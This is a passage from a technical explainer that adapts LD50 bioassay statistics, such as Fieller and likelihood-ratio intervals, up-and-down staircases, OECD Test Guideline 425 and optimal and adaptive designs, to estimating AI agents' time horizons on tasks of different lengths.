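They differ in smaller experiments. In *Fiducial Generalized Confidence Interval for Median Lethal Dose (LD50)*, E, Hannig and Iyer (2009) recalculated the intervals for examples that Williams had made up, each with five animals at each of five doses and log doses from −2 to 2. Four of these examples are below, with limits for the log of the LD50.

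| Deaths out of 5 at each dose | Delta | Likelihood ratio | Fieller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 | −1.66 to 0.44 | −2.63 to 0.49 | −3.36 to 0.75 |
| 2, 2, 4, 3, 5 | −2.49 to 0.45 | −12.34 to 0.33 | below 0.59 or above 62.76 |
| 1, 3, 2, 4, 4 | −1.86 to 0.95 | −11.59 to 1.65 | any value |
| 0, 0, 4, 5, 5 | none | −0.70 to 0.11 | none |

The first and third rows differ only in whether one animal survived the highest dose. Its survival widens Fieller's interval from a bounded one to the whole line but barely changes the delta interval. In the last row, only one dose killed some but not all of its animals, so the best-fitting curve is a vertical step and the slope has no finite estimate. The delta method and Fieller's theorem both need that estimate and its standard error, so neither can give an interval. The likelihood ratio still gives a sensible one because it needs only the likelihood.

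Likelihood-ratio intervals can also be unbounded, but only when the likelihood-ratio test fails to reject a slope of zero. This usually happens a little less often than *g* exceeding 1.

Several refinements are meant for small samples, where the chi-square distribution is only a rough approximation. Harris and colleagues studied a Bartlett adjustment, which rescales the likelihood-ratio statistic so that its mean matches that of the chi-square distribution. They also proposed the score test, which tests a candidate median by the slope of the log-likelihood there. *Small Sample LD50 Confidence Intervals Using Saddlepoint Approximations* (Paige and Chapman, 2011) combines Fieller's idea with a saddlepoint approximation, which follows the tails of a distribution more closely than the normal curve does.

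### How often the intervals contain the true value

In 1983 Abdelbasit and Plackett reported simulations in which the delta and Fieller intervals had similar coverage, which seemed to favour the delta interval because it is simpler. Sitter and Wu (1993), in *On the Accuracy of Fieller Intervals for Binary Response Data*, compared the two in theory and in a larger set of simulations, and found Fieller's generally better. Faraggi, Izikson and Reiser (2003), in *Confidence intervals for the 50 per cent response dose*, still described a controversy. They compared both methods with likelihood-ratio intervals, an adjusted version of those intervals, and an approximate bootstrap.

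Differences in *g* explain much of the disagreement. *Penalized Fieller's Confidence Interval for the Ratio of Bivariate Normal Means* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) simulated ratios with denominators at various distances from zero, 10,000 times for each setting. It also tested a modified Fieller method that pushes the estimated denominator away from zero just far enough to keep the interval finite. The table shows coverage for nominal 95% intervals with samples of 20. The first column gives the value of *g* when the estimates equal the true values.

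| *g* | Delta | Fieller | Modified Fieller | Fieller interval unbounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 94.8% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 93.6% | 94.9% | 95.7% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 92.1% | 95.2% | 97.1% | 21% |
| 0.8 | 90.8% | 95.3% | 96.2% | 40% |
| 3 | 84.1% | 95.0% | 83.7% | 80% |

Fieller's method maintains its nominal coverage throughout, though at the bottom of the table it does so mostly by giving unbounded sets. The modified version works well over most of the range and then fails, as expected from Gleser and Hwang's theorem. When the delta method's interval missed at *g* = 0.2 or higher, the true ratio was almost always above the upper limit. For an agent whose horizon is towards the long end of the tasks, such a miss understates how capable the agent might be.

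Publishing only the bounded intervals, as researchers are tempted to do, invalidates the coverage guarantee. In the last row of the table, Fieller's sets missed the true value about 5% of the time, and only 20% of them were bounded. If all the misses were among the bounded sets, only about 75% of those sets contained the true value. An evaluator who leaves agents with unbounded horizon intervals off a chart makes the same selection.

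Those figures are for normally distributed measurements. Wang and colleagues also simulated yes-or-no data modelled on three real experiments. For a data set that Abdelbasit and Plackett had used, with nine doses, a steep curve and a *g* of only 0.05, coverage was 93.9% for the delta method and 95.6% for Fieller's. This may explain why they saw little difference between the methods. For a trial of pain relief in 50 women in labour, with *g* = 0.31, the figures were 90.8% and 97.4%. For an insecticide test with a shallow curve and *g* = 0.44, they were 98.5% and 94.9%. So when *g* is large, the delta interval may be unreliable, with coverage either too low or too high.

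E and colleagues simulated very small experiments with 6, 10 or 20 animals per dose, using six designs and 1,000 data sets for each combination. In one design with six doses and six animals at each, 260 of the data sets had no more than one dose with mixed results. If those count as failures, neither the delta method nor Fieller's could have covered the true value more than 74% of the time. With 20 animals per dose, only four data sets had this problem. In another design, the LD50 was at the second-highest of five doses, similar to a strong agent's horizon being near the end of a task suite. With six animals per dose, the slope was not significantly different from zero in 122 of the 1,000 data sets. When all the problem data sets were excluded, Fieller's intervals were wider than necessary, while the delta and likelihood-ratio intervals were sometimes too narrow.

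Their own method simulates the random numbers that could have produced the observed results, finds the curves consistent with each draw, and takes the interval from the medians of those curves. Its limits are always finite, and the interval contained the true value in 249 of the 260 awkward data sets. But the theorem also applies to this method, so that good record is evidence only about designs like the ones they tried.

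Paige and Chapman judged methods by total coverage and by coverage at each end of the interval. Their saddlepoint intervals generally beat Fieller's, the likelihood ratio and the score test on both measures. Their total coverage was about as good as the Bartlett-adjusted likelihood ratio's, and their coverage at each end was generally better. Coverage at each end matters for agents because someone worried about dangerous capabilities wants an upper limit that the true horizon exceeds only 2.5% of the time, and an opposite error in the lower limit doesn't make up for an upper limit that is exceeded more often.

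### An agent that passes nearly every task

Suppose a stronger agent attempts the 100 tasks of the worked example and succeeds on 20, 20, 19, 19 and 17 of the 20 tasks at each length, from shortest to longest. It still passes 85% of the tasks at 16 hours, the longest length. The fitted line gives a horizon of 176 hours, eleven times the longest task, and *g* is 1.02.

| Method | 95% interval for the horizon |
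|---|---|
| Delta | 4.9 to 6,300 hours |
| Likelihood ratio | 28 hours to tens of billions of hours |
| Fieller | 26 hours or more |

Both limits of the delta interval are wrong. The lower limit of 4.9 hours would mean that the agent fails most 16-hour tasks, but it failed only three out of 20. The upper limit of 6,300 hours, about three working years, comes from assuming that errors are as large above the estimate as below it. The likelihood-ratio interval is bounded, but its upper limit of millions of years is meaningless. Fieller's set has a second piece, made up of horizons far shorter than any physical event. These horizons belong to lines on which the agent does better as tasks get longer, so we can discard them if we assume that success falls with task length. That leaves a lower limit of about 26 hours, close to the likelihood-ratio figure, and no upper limit.

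This is the right thing to report, but standard software may hide it. According to *Inverse Confidence Limits*, part of the manual for the statistics package SAS, the program sets both limits to missing when Fieller's set is unbounded. An evaluator would then see a blank where the data support "at least 26 hours".

Sitter and Wu thought it unreasonable to estimate a median when the slope is not significant, and advised collecting data at other doses. E and colleagues replied that a small experiment may fail to detect a slope that is certainly there. Their reply applies to agents, because earlier agents have all had slopes in a fairly narrow range. If we assume that this agent's log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time task length doubles, as with many others, the horizon becomes 102 hours with an interval from about 35 to 300. The added precision comes entirely from this assumption, which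 the 100 results do not confirm. If the agent's success fell off sharply just beyond 16 hours, the whole interval would be too high.

### When results are not independent

The formulas so far assume that each animal or task responds independently. In Finney's example of grain beetles exposed to ethylene oxide, the death rates scattered around the fitted line far more than independent responses would explain, perhaps because beetles in the same batch shared conditions. To account for the excess scatter, Finney multiplied all the variances by a "heterogeneity factor" of 3.95. He also replaced 1.96 with 2.57, because five degrees of freedom give only a rough estimate of the factor. These changes raised *g* from 0.05 to 0.33. SAS makes the same correction automatically when the fit is poor enough.

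The correction works only when related tasks visibly scatter the points around the fitted line, which they don't always do. If a family contains tasks of many lengths, an agent that is good at the whole family does better at all those lengths, and the points may still lie close to a line. Fieller's method and the likelihood ratio don't solve this problem, because they start from the same understated variances as the delta method. In the worked example, if the 100 tasks were grouped into families in the same proportion as METR's 228 tasks in 79 families, and in the extreme case where tasks in a family always succeed or fail together, they would be only as informative as about 35 independent tasks. Fieller's interval, originally 1.0 to 3.5 hours, would widen to 35 minutes to 7 hours. METR's own intervals account for this by resampling whole families as well as tasks and runs.

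## Up-and-down testing, from the 1940s to the OECD guideline

If a set of tasks is too easy, the results can't give the horizon an upper limit. A tester can often avoid this problem by choosing each task after seeing the last result. Researchers testing explosives during the Second World War developed a simple rule for choosing the next test, which the statisticians Wilfrid Dixon and Alexander Mood published in 1948. The tester drops a weight on a sample of explosive. If the sample explodes, the tester drops the next weight from one step lower, and if it doesn't, from one step higher. *Dose-Finding in Oncology* credits Georg von Békésy, who studied hearing, with a similar design in 1947.

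In a poison test, a death lowers the next log dose by a fixed step *d*, and a survival raises it by *d*. An animal dosed above the LD50 is more likely to die than to survive, so the next dose is usually lower, and after a dose below the LD50 it is usually higher. *Up-and-Down* (Oron and Flournoy, 2024) describes the resulting sequence of doses as a random walk around the target.

A short calculation shows how closely the tests gather there. The sequence cannot step up from one dose to the next twice without stepping back down in between, so in the long run the two kinds of step are equally common. If *P* is the probability of death, then

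share of tests at *x* × (1 − *P*(*x*)) = share of tests at (*x* + *d*) × *P*(*x* + *d*)

Suppose tolerances are normally distributed, doses are one standard deviation apart, and one of the doses is the LD50. The chance of death is 50% at the LD50 and 84% one step above it, so the higher dose gets 59% as many tests as the LD50 (0.5 / 0.84). Repeating this calculation in both directions gives 42% of tests at the LD50, 25% at each neighbouring dose and 4% at each dose two steps away.

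The same balance leads to Dixon and Mood's estimator. Each step up starts with a survival at the lower dose, and each step down starts with a death at the higher one. The deaths therefore form the same pattern as the survivals, but one step higher, and the LD50 lies halfway between the two:

estimated log LD50 = average log dose of the deaths − *d*/2

or

estimated log LD50 = average log dose of the survivals + *d*/2

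Dixon and Mood used whichever outcome was less frequent.

### What the step size changes

The step size does not change the target, but it affects how well the test estimates the median and the slope. The U.S. Naval Ordnance Laboratory's *Statistical Study of Primer Sensitivity Drop-Tests* (1953) compared up-and-down tests with a larger set of 1,439 trials on percussion primers, the small charges that set off a larger one. In the full set, the median firing height was about 2.5 inches and the standard deviation was 0.46 inches. With quarter-inch steps, all seven estimates of the median, from overlapping samples of 50 to 200 trials, fell within the full set's 99% confidence interval, but none of the seven estimates of the 1% or 99% firing height fell within the corresponding intervals. The estimated standard deviations were all too low, at 0.24 to 0.39 inches, because small steps keep nearly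 all the tests close to the median. With half-inch steps, they ranged from 0.27 to 0.66 inches.

The laboratory recommended separate tests for the median and the spread, and advised against using the method for points below 10% or above 90%. A common compromise is a step of about one standard deviation, but testers must then guess the standard deviation, which the test measures badly. According to *Improved Sensitivity Testing of Explosives Using Transformed Up-Down Methods*, they do not usually check the guess afterwards. A poor guess need not seriously affect the estimate of the median. In *The up-and-down method for small samples*, Dixon (1965) modified the procedure so that its average error was nearly independent of the step size and the starting dose.

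### Staircases with other targets

A tester can move the target away from the median by making one direction of movement less likely. In the biased-coin design, which Durham and Flournoy published in 1993, the tester lowers the dose after every response. For a target probability *p* below 50%, the tester raises the dose after a non-response only with probability *p* / (1 − *p*). At the target dose, the chance of moving down is *p*, and the chance of moving up is (1 − *p*) × *p* / (1 − *p*), which is also *p*, so the sequence settles around that dose.

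For targets above 50%, the rule is reversed. A trial of the sedative propofol, *Determination of the 90% effective dose of propofol combined with oliceridine*, increased the next patient's dose after every failure of sedation. After a success, it drew a random number from 1 to 9, lowered the next dose if the number was 1, and otherwise kept the dose the same. At the dose that works for 90% of patients, the chance of moving up is 10% and the chance of moving down is 90% × 1/9, also 10%.

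Researchers in psychophysics, who study perception, needed a different target for another reason. In many hearing tests the listener chooses between two intervals and is right half the time by guessing, so 50% correct may mean that the listener hears nothing. Levitt's *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics* (1971) is the standard paper on the "transformed" staircases that solve this problem. The tester makes the sound quieter only after several correct answers in a row, and louder after any mistake. As Tan and Pizlo explain in teaching slides, the staircase settles where the sound is equally likely to get quieter or louder. If quieter sounds require two correct answers in a row, this happens when *p*² = 0.5, where *p* is the probability of a correct answer, or at 70.7% correct. If they require four, it happens when *p*⁴ = 0.5, or at 84.1%.

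A rule that lengthens the task only after three successes in a row, and shortens it after any failure, suits agents well. It targets a success rate of 79.4%, so the runs gather very near the 80% horizon. Such targets are approximate. *Centered Isotonic Regression* (2017) studied a rule that raises the dose after two non-responses in a row. The simple calculation puts that rule's target at a 29.3% response rate, but the doses centre slightly lower.

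Staircases become slower as the target success rate approaches 0% or 100%. A biased-coin staircase aimed at an agent's 98% horizon would lengthen the task after only one success in 49. Christensen and Novik (2026), in *Stop using limiting stimuli as a measure of sensitivities of energetic materials*, simulated three sequential methods for targets from 10% to 90%. After 30 trials, the biased-coin method gave better estimates than an ordinary staircase with a fitted probit line, but for targets away from the median, its confidence intervals contained the true value too rarely. They recommended about 100 trials when the interval must be reliable.

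Christensen and Novik mainly criticized the United Nations' "1-in-6" test, a popular procedure that does not estimate any percentile. The operator lowers the load on an explosive until six trials in a row produce no reaction. The result depends on which loads the operator tries, though many researchers have taken it to be the load that sets off one sample in six. In their own experiments with the explosive PETN, the result was 80 newtons with the standard loads and 48 with all the intermediate ones, enough to change the classification from insensitive to sensitive. An evaluator who reported the longest task length at which an agent succeeded six times in a row would have the same problem.

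### OECD Test Guideline 425

The up-and-down method entered routine toxicology because it uses few animals. *An Up-and-Down Procedure for Acute Toxicity Testing* (Bruce, 1985) reviewed 48 conventional tests at Procter & Gamble, most of which had used 40 to 50 rats. The great majority of the rats that died had died within a day or two, so a tester could wait for each result before dosing the next animal. In simulations based on ten of those tests, the up-and-down method needed six to nine animals. Its 95% confidence intervals were about ±32%, compared with ±15% for the full tests. Bruce expected six to ten animals to be enough if the first guess was within a factor of two of the LD50.

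The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that publishes standard methods for testing chemicals, made a version of this procedure international guideline 425 in *Acute Oral Toxicity* (1998). The revised guideline, *Acute Oral Toxicity* (2022), works as follows.

The first animal, usually a female rat, receives a dose one step below the best guess at the LD50. With no information to go on, the tester starts at 175 mg per kilogram of body weight. Starting low reduces suffering, and it also matters for the statistics, since estimates are biased towards the starting dose. The default step is a factor of 3.2, or half a unit on the base-10 log scale, which gives the doses 1.75, 5.5, 17.5, 55, 175, 550 and 2,000 mg/kg. The tester normally waits 48 hours, then raises the dose if the animal survived and lowers it if the animal died. Testing stops as soon as one of these conditions holds:

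- Three animals in a row survive at the highest permitted dose, usually 2,000 mg/kg. The tester then reports that the LD50 is above that dose.
- Five reversals occur among six consecutive animals, meaning that deaths and survivals strictly alternate.
- At least four animals have followed the first reversal, and the data favour one LD50 clearly enough over higher and lower values.
- Fifteen animals have received a dose.

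To check the third condition, the tester takes the geometric mean of the doses from the first reversal onwards as a rough estimate of the LD50. The results must be more than 2.5 times as likely under this estimate as under both an LD50 2.5 times higher and one 2.5 times lower. In the OECD's example, the rough estimate after nine animals was 1,293 mg/kg and the two likelihood ratios were 4.21 and 3.44, so testing stopped. Most tests need four to six animals after the first reversal.

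The final LD50 is a maximum likelihood estimate from a probit curve whose standard deviation the tester normally fixes at 0.5 log units. Bruce had found that doubling the assumed standard deviation changed the LD50 only slightly but nearly doubled its standard error. An interval based on an assumed standard deviation therefore mostly reflects the assumption. The revised guideline instead uses a likelihood-ratio interval, which allows the standard deviation to vary. If all animals survive at or below one dose and all die at or above the next, the interval runs from the first dose to the second.

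The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Description of Performance and Confidence Intervals for the Revised Up-and-Down Procedure* (2001) reports simulations of these intervals for a draft of the revision. The slope in the table is the increase in probits for a tenfold increase in dose. In the simulations, the true LD50 was 600 mg/kg and testing started at 175 mg/kg.

| Slope | Coverage of 95% intervals | Share of intervals that were finite | Median ratio of upper to lower limit |
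|---|---|---|---|
| 8.33 | 93.8% | 100% | 4.0 |
| 4 | 89.2% | 96.9% | 4.2 |
| 2 | 89.0% | 77.8% | 10.5 |
| 0.8 | 84.0% | 55.3% | 63 |
| 0.5 | 81.0% | 48.2% | over 1,000 |

Across true LD50s from 1.5 to 3,500 mg/kg, coverage was 89 to 97% for a slope of 2 and 73 to 82% for a slope of 0.5. These figures make the intervals look more reliable than they are, because the EPA counted every infinite interval as containing the true value. In the bottom row, only about 61% of the finite intervals contained it.

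Bruce's products had an average slope of about 8, which is why so few rats were enough. An agent whose log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length has a slope of only about 1.2 in the same units. With as few runs as Bruce used rats, its horizon would often have no finite confidence interval.

### A staircase for an agent

For an agent the direction is reversed, so a success leads to a longer task and a failure to a shorter one. Suppose a tester starts with a 15-minute task, changes the length by a factor of four each time, and uses a new task for every run.

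| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task length | 15 min | 1 h | 4 h | 1 h | 4 h | 16 h | 4 h | 1 h | 15 min | 1 h | 4 h | 1 h |
| Result | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass | fail | pass |

The five failures, the less frequent outcome, were one at 1 hour, three at 4 hours and one at 16 hours, so their geometric mean is 4 hours. Dixon and Mood's estimate of the horizon is half a step below that mean, a factor of two, which gives 2 hours. A maximum likelihood fit with the slope fixed at 0.6 gives about 2.5 hours, with a 95% interval from roughly 35 minutes to 11 hours. Twelve runs are therefore enough to locate the horizon only roughly.

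How many runs a long staircase saves depends on how the tester would otherwise have chosen the task lengths. The agent in the earlier worked example had a horizon of 1 hour 50 minutes, estimated from 100 tasks spread evenly over five lengths. A long staircase would put 35% of its runs at one hour and 33% at four hours, and would need about 77 runs to estimate the median equally well. If the tester had no idea of the horizon and spread the tasks evenly from a few seconds to 64 hours, a staircase would need fewer than half as many runs as that test. Matching the precision of Bruce's rat tests would take about 250 runs. The 77-run staircase would also measure the slope less precisely than the 100 tasks, with a standard error of 0.33 instead of 0.24, so it would give a worse estimate of the 98% horizon.

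The tester can also run out of tasks near an agent's median. The 77-run staircase would use about 27 one-hour tasks and 26 four-hour tasks, but the example suite has only 20 of each, and running the same tasks again would not make up the difference. A stronger agent would reach lengths with few or no tasks. If the tester then followed the OECD's rule and stopped after three successes in a row at the longest length, an agent whose horizon was exactly that length would have a one-in-eight chance of passing all three.

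Tasks of the same length can also differ in difficulty, which can make the staircase settle at the wrong length. If the four-hour tasks in the suite happened to be as easy for the agent as the one-hour tasks, a long staircase would put the horizon at about 3.5 hours instead of 1 hour 50 minutes. The evenly spread design would also overestimate the horizon, at about 3.1 hours, but it relies less on the tasks near the median.

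Waiting for each result also takes time. With 48 hours between animals, a nine-animal test takes more than two weeks. If each agent run took forty minutes, 77 runs in sequence would take about two days, whereas an evaluator with enough computers could run a fixed set of tasks all at once. Since the 1960s statisticians have designed staircases that test two or more animals at each step, and an evaluator could run several tasks of one length together. The evaluator could also calculate which task would add the most information, instead of always moving by one step.

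## Where to place the tests: optimal designs and adaptive testing of AI

An evaluator learns most about an agent's horizon from runs whose outcome is hard to predict. Fisher information quantifies this by measuring how sharply, on average, the log-likelihood peaks around the true value. Information from independent runs adds up, and in large samples the variance of the estimate is one divided by the total information.

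Suppose for now that the evaluator knows the slope β and wants only the median horizon *h*. A small rise in log₂ *h* raises the log-odds of success by β times as much. If *P* is the probability of success, the log-likelihood of a run then changes at a rate of β(1 − *P*) if the run succeeds and −β*P* if it fails. The Fisher information is the average square of this rate:

information per run = *P* × β²(1 − *P*)² + (1 − *P*) × β²*P*² = β²*P*(1 − *P*)

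The product *P*(1 − *P*) is 0.25 when *P* is 50%, 0.16 at 80% and about 0.01 at 99%. One run on a task that the agent has a 50% chance of completing therefore gives about as much information as 25 runs on tasks that it completes 99% of the time. Information also grows with the square of the slope, so an agent whose success falls off half as steeply needs four times as many runs for the same precision.

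In the earlier worked example, 100 tasks spread evenly over five lengths gave a horizon of 1 hour 50 minutes and a slope of 0.632 per doubling. The average value of *P*(1 − *P*) was 0.144, and the standard error of the horizon was 0.42 doublings, so the 95% interval extended by a factor of about 1.8 each way. If all 100 tasks were at the horizon, the total information would be 100 × 0.632² × 0.25, or 9.99, and the standard error would be 0.32 doublings. The factor would fall to about 1.5, and the interval would run from 1.2 to 2.8 hours instead of 1.0 to 3.2. Only 57 tasks at the horizon would be needed to match the precision of the original 100.

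### Designs for the median, the slope and the tail

Tasks of a single length are not enough to estimate the slope. If an agent succeeds on 60 of 100 one-hour tasks, its horizon is longer than an hour, but how much longer depends on the slope. With a slope of 0.6 the horizon is about 1 hour 36 minutes, and with a slope of 1.2 it is about 1 hour 16 minutes.

An evaluator who wants both the median and the slope needs at least two lengths. Suppose half of the tasks have log-odds of success of +*c* and the other half −*c*. The information about the height of the line is then proportional to *P*(1 − *P*), and the information about its slope to *c*²*P*(1 − *P*). The usual criterion, called D-optimality, maximises the product of the two, which makes the joint confidence region for height and slope as small as possible. The product is largest when *c* × *P*(1 − *P*) is largest, and setting the derivative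 to zero gives

*c*(2*P* − 1) = 1

The solution is *c* = 1.543, which gives success rates of 82.4% and 17.6%. *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2015) gives the same values. Adding more lengths does not help, because some symmetric two-point design is at least as good as any other by this criterion. *Design Issues for Generalized Linear Models* (Khuri, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2006) describes the proof, by Thomas Mathew and Bikas Sinha. For the agent in the worked example, the two lengths are about 20 minutes and 10 hours.

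The best placement changes again when the target is a tail horizon. If the slope is unknown and the target success rate is between 8% and 92%, the same mathematics puts every task at the target length. Outside that range, nearly all tasks at the target length would succeed or nearly all would fail, so the best design instead divides the tasks between the lengths with success rates of 92% and 8%. For a target success rate above 92% with log-odds γ, the share of tasks at the easier length is (1 + 2.40/γ)/2. For a 95% target this share is 91%, which agrees with the figures Khuri and colleagues computed for the dose that affects 95% of subjects.

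The agent in the worked example has a 98% horizon of about a minute and a half. The best design for estimating it has 81 tasks of 8 minutes and 19 tasks of 25 hours. The long tasks help estimate the slope precisely, which the evaluator needs to extrapolate from 8 minutes to a minute and a half. The table compares four ways of placing 100 unrelated tasks. Each entry is the factor by which a 95% interval from the delta method extends above and below the estimate.

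| Placement of 100 tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 98% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 1 hour 50 minutes | 1.5 | no estimate | no estimate |
| 20 at each of five lengths | 1.8 | 2.1 | 5.1 |
| 50 at 20 minutes, 50 at 10 hours | 1.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| 81 at 8 minutes, 19 at 25 hours | 2.7 | 2.2 | 3.5 |

The evenly spread design does almost as well as the D-optimal one, and it can also reveal whether the true curve bends, which the table doesn't measure. Results at only two lengths can't reveal a bend, because a line always passes exactly through two points. Nguyen and Fithian found a bend in METR's data, where tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for agents. A design with most of its tasks at 8 minutes would miss it. Checking for a bend need not take many more tasks. According to Cochran (1972), in *Experiments for Non-Linear Functions*, Finney showed that a drug test with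 four dose levels needs no more subjects than one with two.

### Designing without knowing the answer

All of these designs require the evaluator to know the horizon already. Cochran illustrated this problem with a statistician who promises to design the best experiment for estimating a quantity if the experimenter first supplies its value, but an experimenter who knew the value would not need the statistician.

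Fisher met this problem in 1922, when a laboratory wanted to estimate how many microscopic organisms a liquid contained. Its test could detect only whether a sample had any organisms in it. The most informative dilution leaves 20% of samples sterile, but finding it requires knowing the density, which the laboratory might know only to within a factor of 100 or 1,000. Fisher instead used a series of twofold dilutions long enough to cover the whole range. Twelve dilutions were enough for a hundredfold uncertainty and 15 for a thousandfold one. An evaluator who spreads tasks from seconds to days is likewise covering the range in which an agent's median-success task length might fall.

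A bad guess at the horizon does less harm with agents than with most poisons, because agents' slopes are shallower. If the slope is known, a run on a task seven times too long or too short still provides half of the maximum information. For the products in Bruce's rat tests, a dose wrong by a factor of about 1.5 would have halved the information. The two-length design also tolerates bad guesses. If the guess is four times too low, the interval for the median still extends by a factor of 1.8 each way. If it is 16 times too low, the factor rises to 3.2.

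A Bayesian evaluator puts a probability distribution over possible horizons and slopes, and chooses the design that performs best on average over that distribution. The more uncertain the horizon, the more task lengths the design needs. Khuri and colleagues calculated such designs for several degrees of uncertainty. At the agent's slope, their results correspond to two or three lengths when the horizon is uncertain by a factor of five in each direction, and six to eight when the factor is about 700.

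The evaluator can also learn the answer along the way. In 1951 Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro proposed a procedure that moves up or down after each result, like a staircase, but with ever smaller steps. For an agent's median, the most efficient version after run number *n* is

change in log₂ task length = (result − ½) × 4 / (β*n*)

where the result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. With a slope of 0.632, the first result changes the length by 3.2 doublings and the tenth by about a third of a doubling. The procedure converges on the median, but a bad starting point can make it very slow, since the steps shrink whether or not the tests have come near the target. In 1985 C. F. Jeff Wu suggested fitting a logistic curve to all the results so far and placing the next test at the current estimate of the target. Wu's simulations showed how poorly the Robbins-Monro procedure performed in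 small experiments.

*Revisiting the Langlie procedure* (2024) explains that testers can usually try explosives and other single-use devices only one at a time, so updating the design after every result suits them. For agents, testing in stages is more practical. The first 20 tasks might cover a wide range of lengths, and testers could use those results to choose the lengths of the next 40.

Recent methods train a neural network in advance to choose the tests. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *ALINE*, tried this on the curve that psychologists use for perception, which has a threshold, a slope, a guess rate and a lapse rate. The lapse rate is the chance of a mistake on even the easiest stimulus, so it corresponds to the gap between an agent's ceiling and 100%. The network placed its tests near the threshold when the goal was to estimate the threshold and slope, and at the extremes when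 the goal was to estimate the guess and lapse rates. An older method that aimed at all four quantities together did worse on the guess and lapse rates, because the threshold and slope dominated its choices. An evaluator who tests an agent only near its median will likewise learn almost nothing about its ceiling.

Earlier agents' results are the obvious source of a first guess for a new agent, but they can mislead if the new agent is unusual. *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extended the network to accept such outside information and discard whatever conflicts with incoming results. In simulations, good information sped up the early stages of an experiment, and bad information did little harm.

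### What long tasks cost

The calculations so far count every task equally, but a 16-hour task takes far more skilled work than a 15-minute one. Suppose that each task takes eight hours to write and check, and that four people then attempt it, each taking the task's full length. The 100 tasks of the worked example would take about 2,500 hours of skilled work. The 20 longest would account for 57% of those hours. They would supply 15% of the information about the median and 35% of the information about the slope.

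If only the median matters and the slope is known, the evaluator should maximise information per hour of work. Moving to slightly shorter tasks is worthwhile as long as the percentage saving in cost exceeds the percentage loss of information. The two are equal when

*P* = ½ + ½ × *s* × 0.693 / β

Here *s* is the share of a task's cost that grows in proportion to its length, and 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. If every task costs the same, *s* is zero and the best success rate to test at is 50%, as before. Under the costs assumed above, it is 66%, which this agent reaches on tasks of about 51 minutes.

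If the whole cost is proportional to length, *s* is 1 and the formula gives an impossible success rate of 105%. Information per hour then keeps rising however short the tasks get. Where the agent nearly always succeeds, halving the length halves the cost, but the chance of failure, and with it the information, falls by only about 47%. In theory, the most efficient way to measure a two-hour horizon would then be to give the agent an enormous number of tasks lasting a few seconds, but the estimate would depend entirely on the assumed slope and on the line staying straight.

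The same dependence undermines the more modest shift to 51 minutes. With 2,500 hours, an evaluator could use 163 tasks at the median, for an interval that extends by a factor of 1.40 each way, or 220 tasks of 51 minutes, for a factor of 1.36. But if the true slope were 20% shallower than assumed, the horizon estimate from the shorter tasks would be too low by a factor of 1.2, which far outweighs the gain in precision. The time that long tasks take is a good reason to use fewer very long ones, but it doesn't justify moving far from the median.

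When an agent's horizon is longer than any task in the suite, the evaluator cannot place tasks near it. Suppose an agent has a horizon of 100 hours and a slope of 0.6, and the longest available tasks take 16 hours. Even the best arrangement of 100 tasks leaves the horizon uncertain by a factor of more than eight in each direction if the slope has to be estimated from the same data. A few 100-hour tasks would be expensive, but shorter tasks cannot replace them.

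Running the agent also costs money. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, collected costs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents. One attempt at a task from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, cost a median of $3.26, ranging from 8 cents to $32 depending on the agent. The evaluator has to pay for these runs again with every agent, but can reuse one set of human times for all of them.

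### More tasks or more runs

Once a task exists, running it again is much cheaper than creating another. But two runs of an agent on the same task tend to agree. Let *r* be the correlation between them, among tasks of a given length. Each run has variance *P*(1 − *P*), and each pair of runs has a covariance of *r* times that amount. The average of *R* runs therefore has the variance

*P*(1 − *P*) × [1 + (*R* − 1)*r*] / *R*

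The average of *N* independent runs would have a variance of *P*(1 − *P*) / *N*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent runs that a task is worth:

*N* = *R* / (1 + (*R* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.7, eight runs give about as much information as 8 / 5.9, or 1.4, independent runs. *N* cannot exceed 1/*r*, which is 1.43, however many runs the evaluator adds. A correlation this high is realistic. METR's agent built on GPT-5 had mixed results on only about a third of the tasks near its horizon. If it had a 50% chance of success on each of those tasks, *r* was about 0.67.

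Running each of 100 tasks at the median eight times instead of once would narrow the 95% interval from a factor of 1.54 to 1.45. Using the same 800 runs on 800 unrelated tasks would narrow it to 1.16. METR's six runs on each of 228 tasks total 1,368 runs, which at *r* = 0.7 give as much information as about 304 independent runs. The first run on each task supplies 228 of these, and the other 1,140 add only 76. Grouping the tasks into families reduces both figures further.

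How many runs to make depends on the relative costs. The variance for a given budget is lowest when

*R* = √[(cost of a task / cost of a run) × (1 − *r*) / *r*]

Under the assumptions above, a two-hour task takes 16 hours of work to prepare, which costs $1,600 at $100 an hour. If each run costs $3.26, an evaluator who will test only one agent should make about 14 runs per task. If 26 agents share the tasks, as in Nguyen and Fithian's data, each agent's share of the cost is $62 per task, and the best number is about three runs. The exact number matters little, because three runs on the same task provide as much information as 1.25 independent runs, and 14 provide as much as 1.39.

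METR's second public data release has more tasks but fewer runs than its first. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) counts 170 tasks and 41,629 runs in the first release, and 228 tasks and 24,008 runs in the second. Part of the drop in runs may reflect the number of agents, since 33 agents had enough data for that paper's analysis in the first release and 20 in the second.

### Adaptive tests for AI systems

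Educational testing has used Fisher information to choose questions for decades. In a computerised adaptive test, each question has a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*, which is how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. For a person of ability θ,

log-odds of a correct answer = *a*(θ − *b*)

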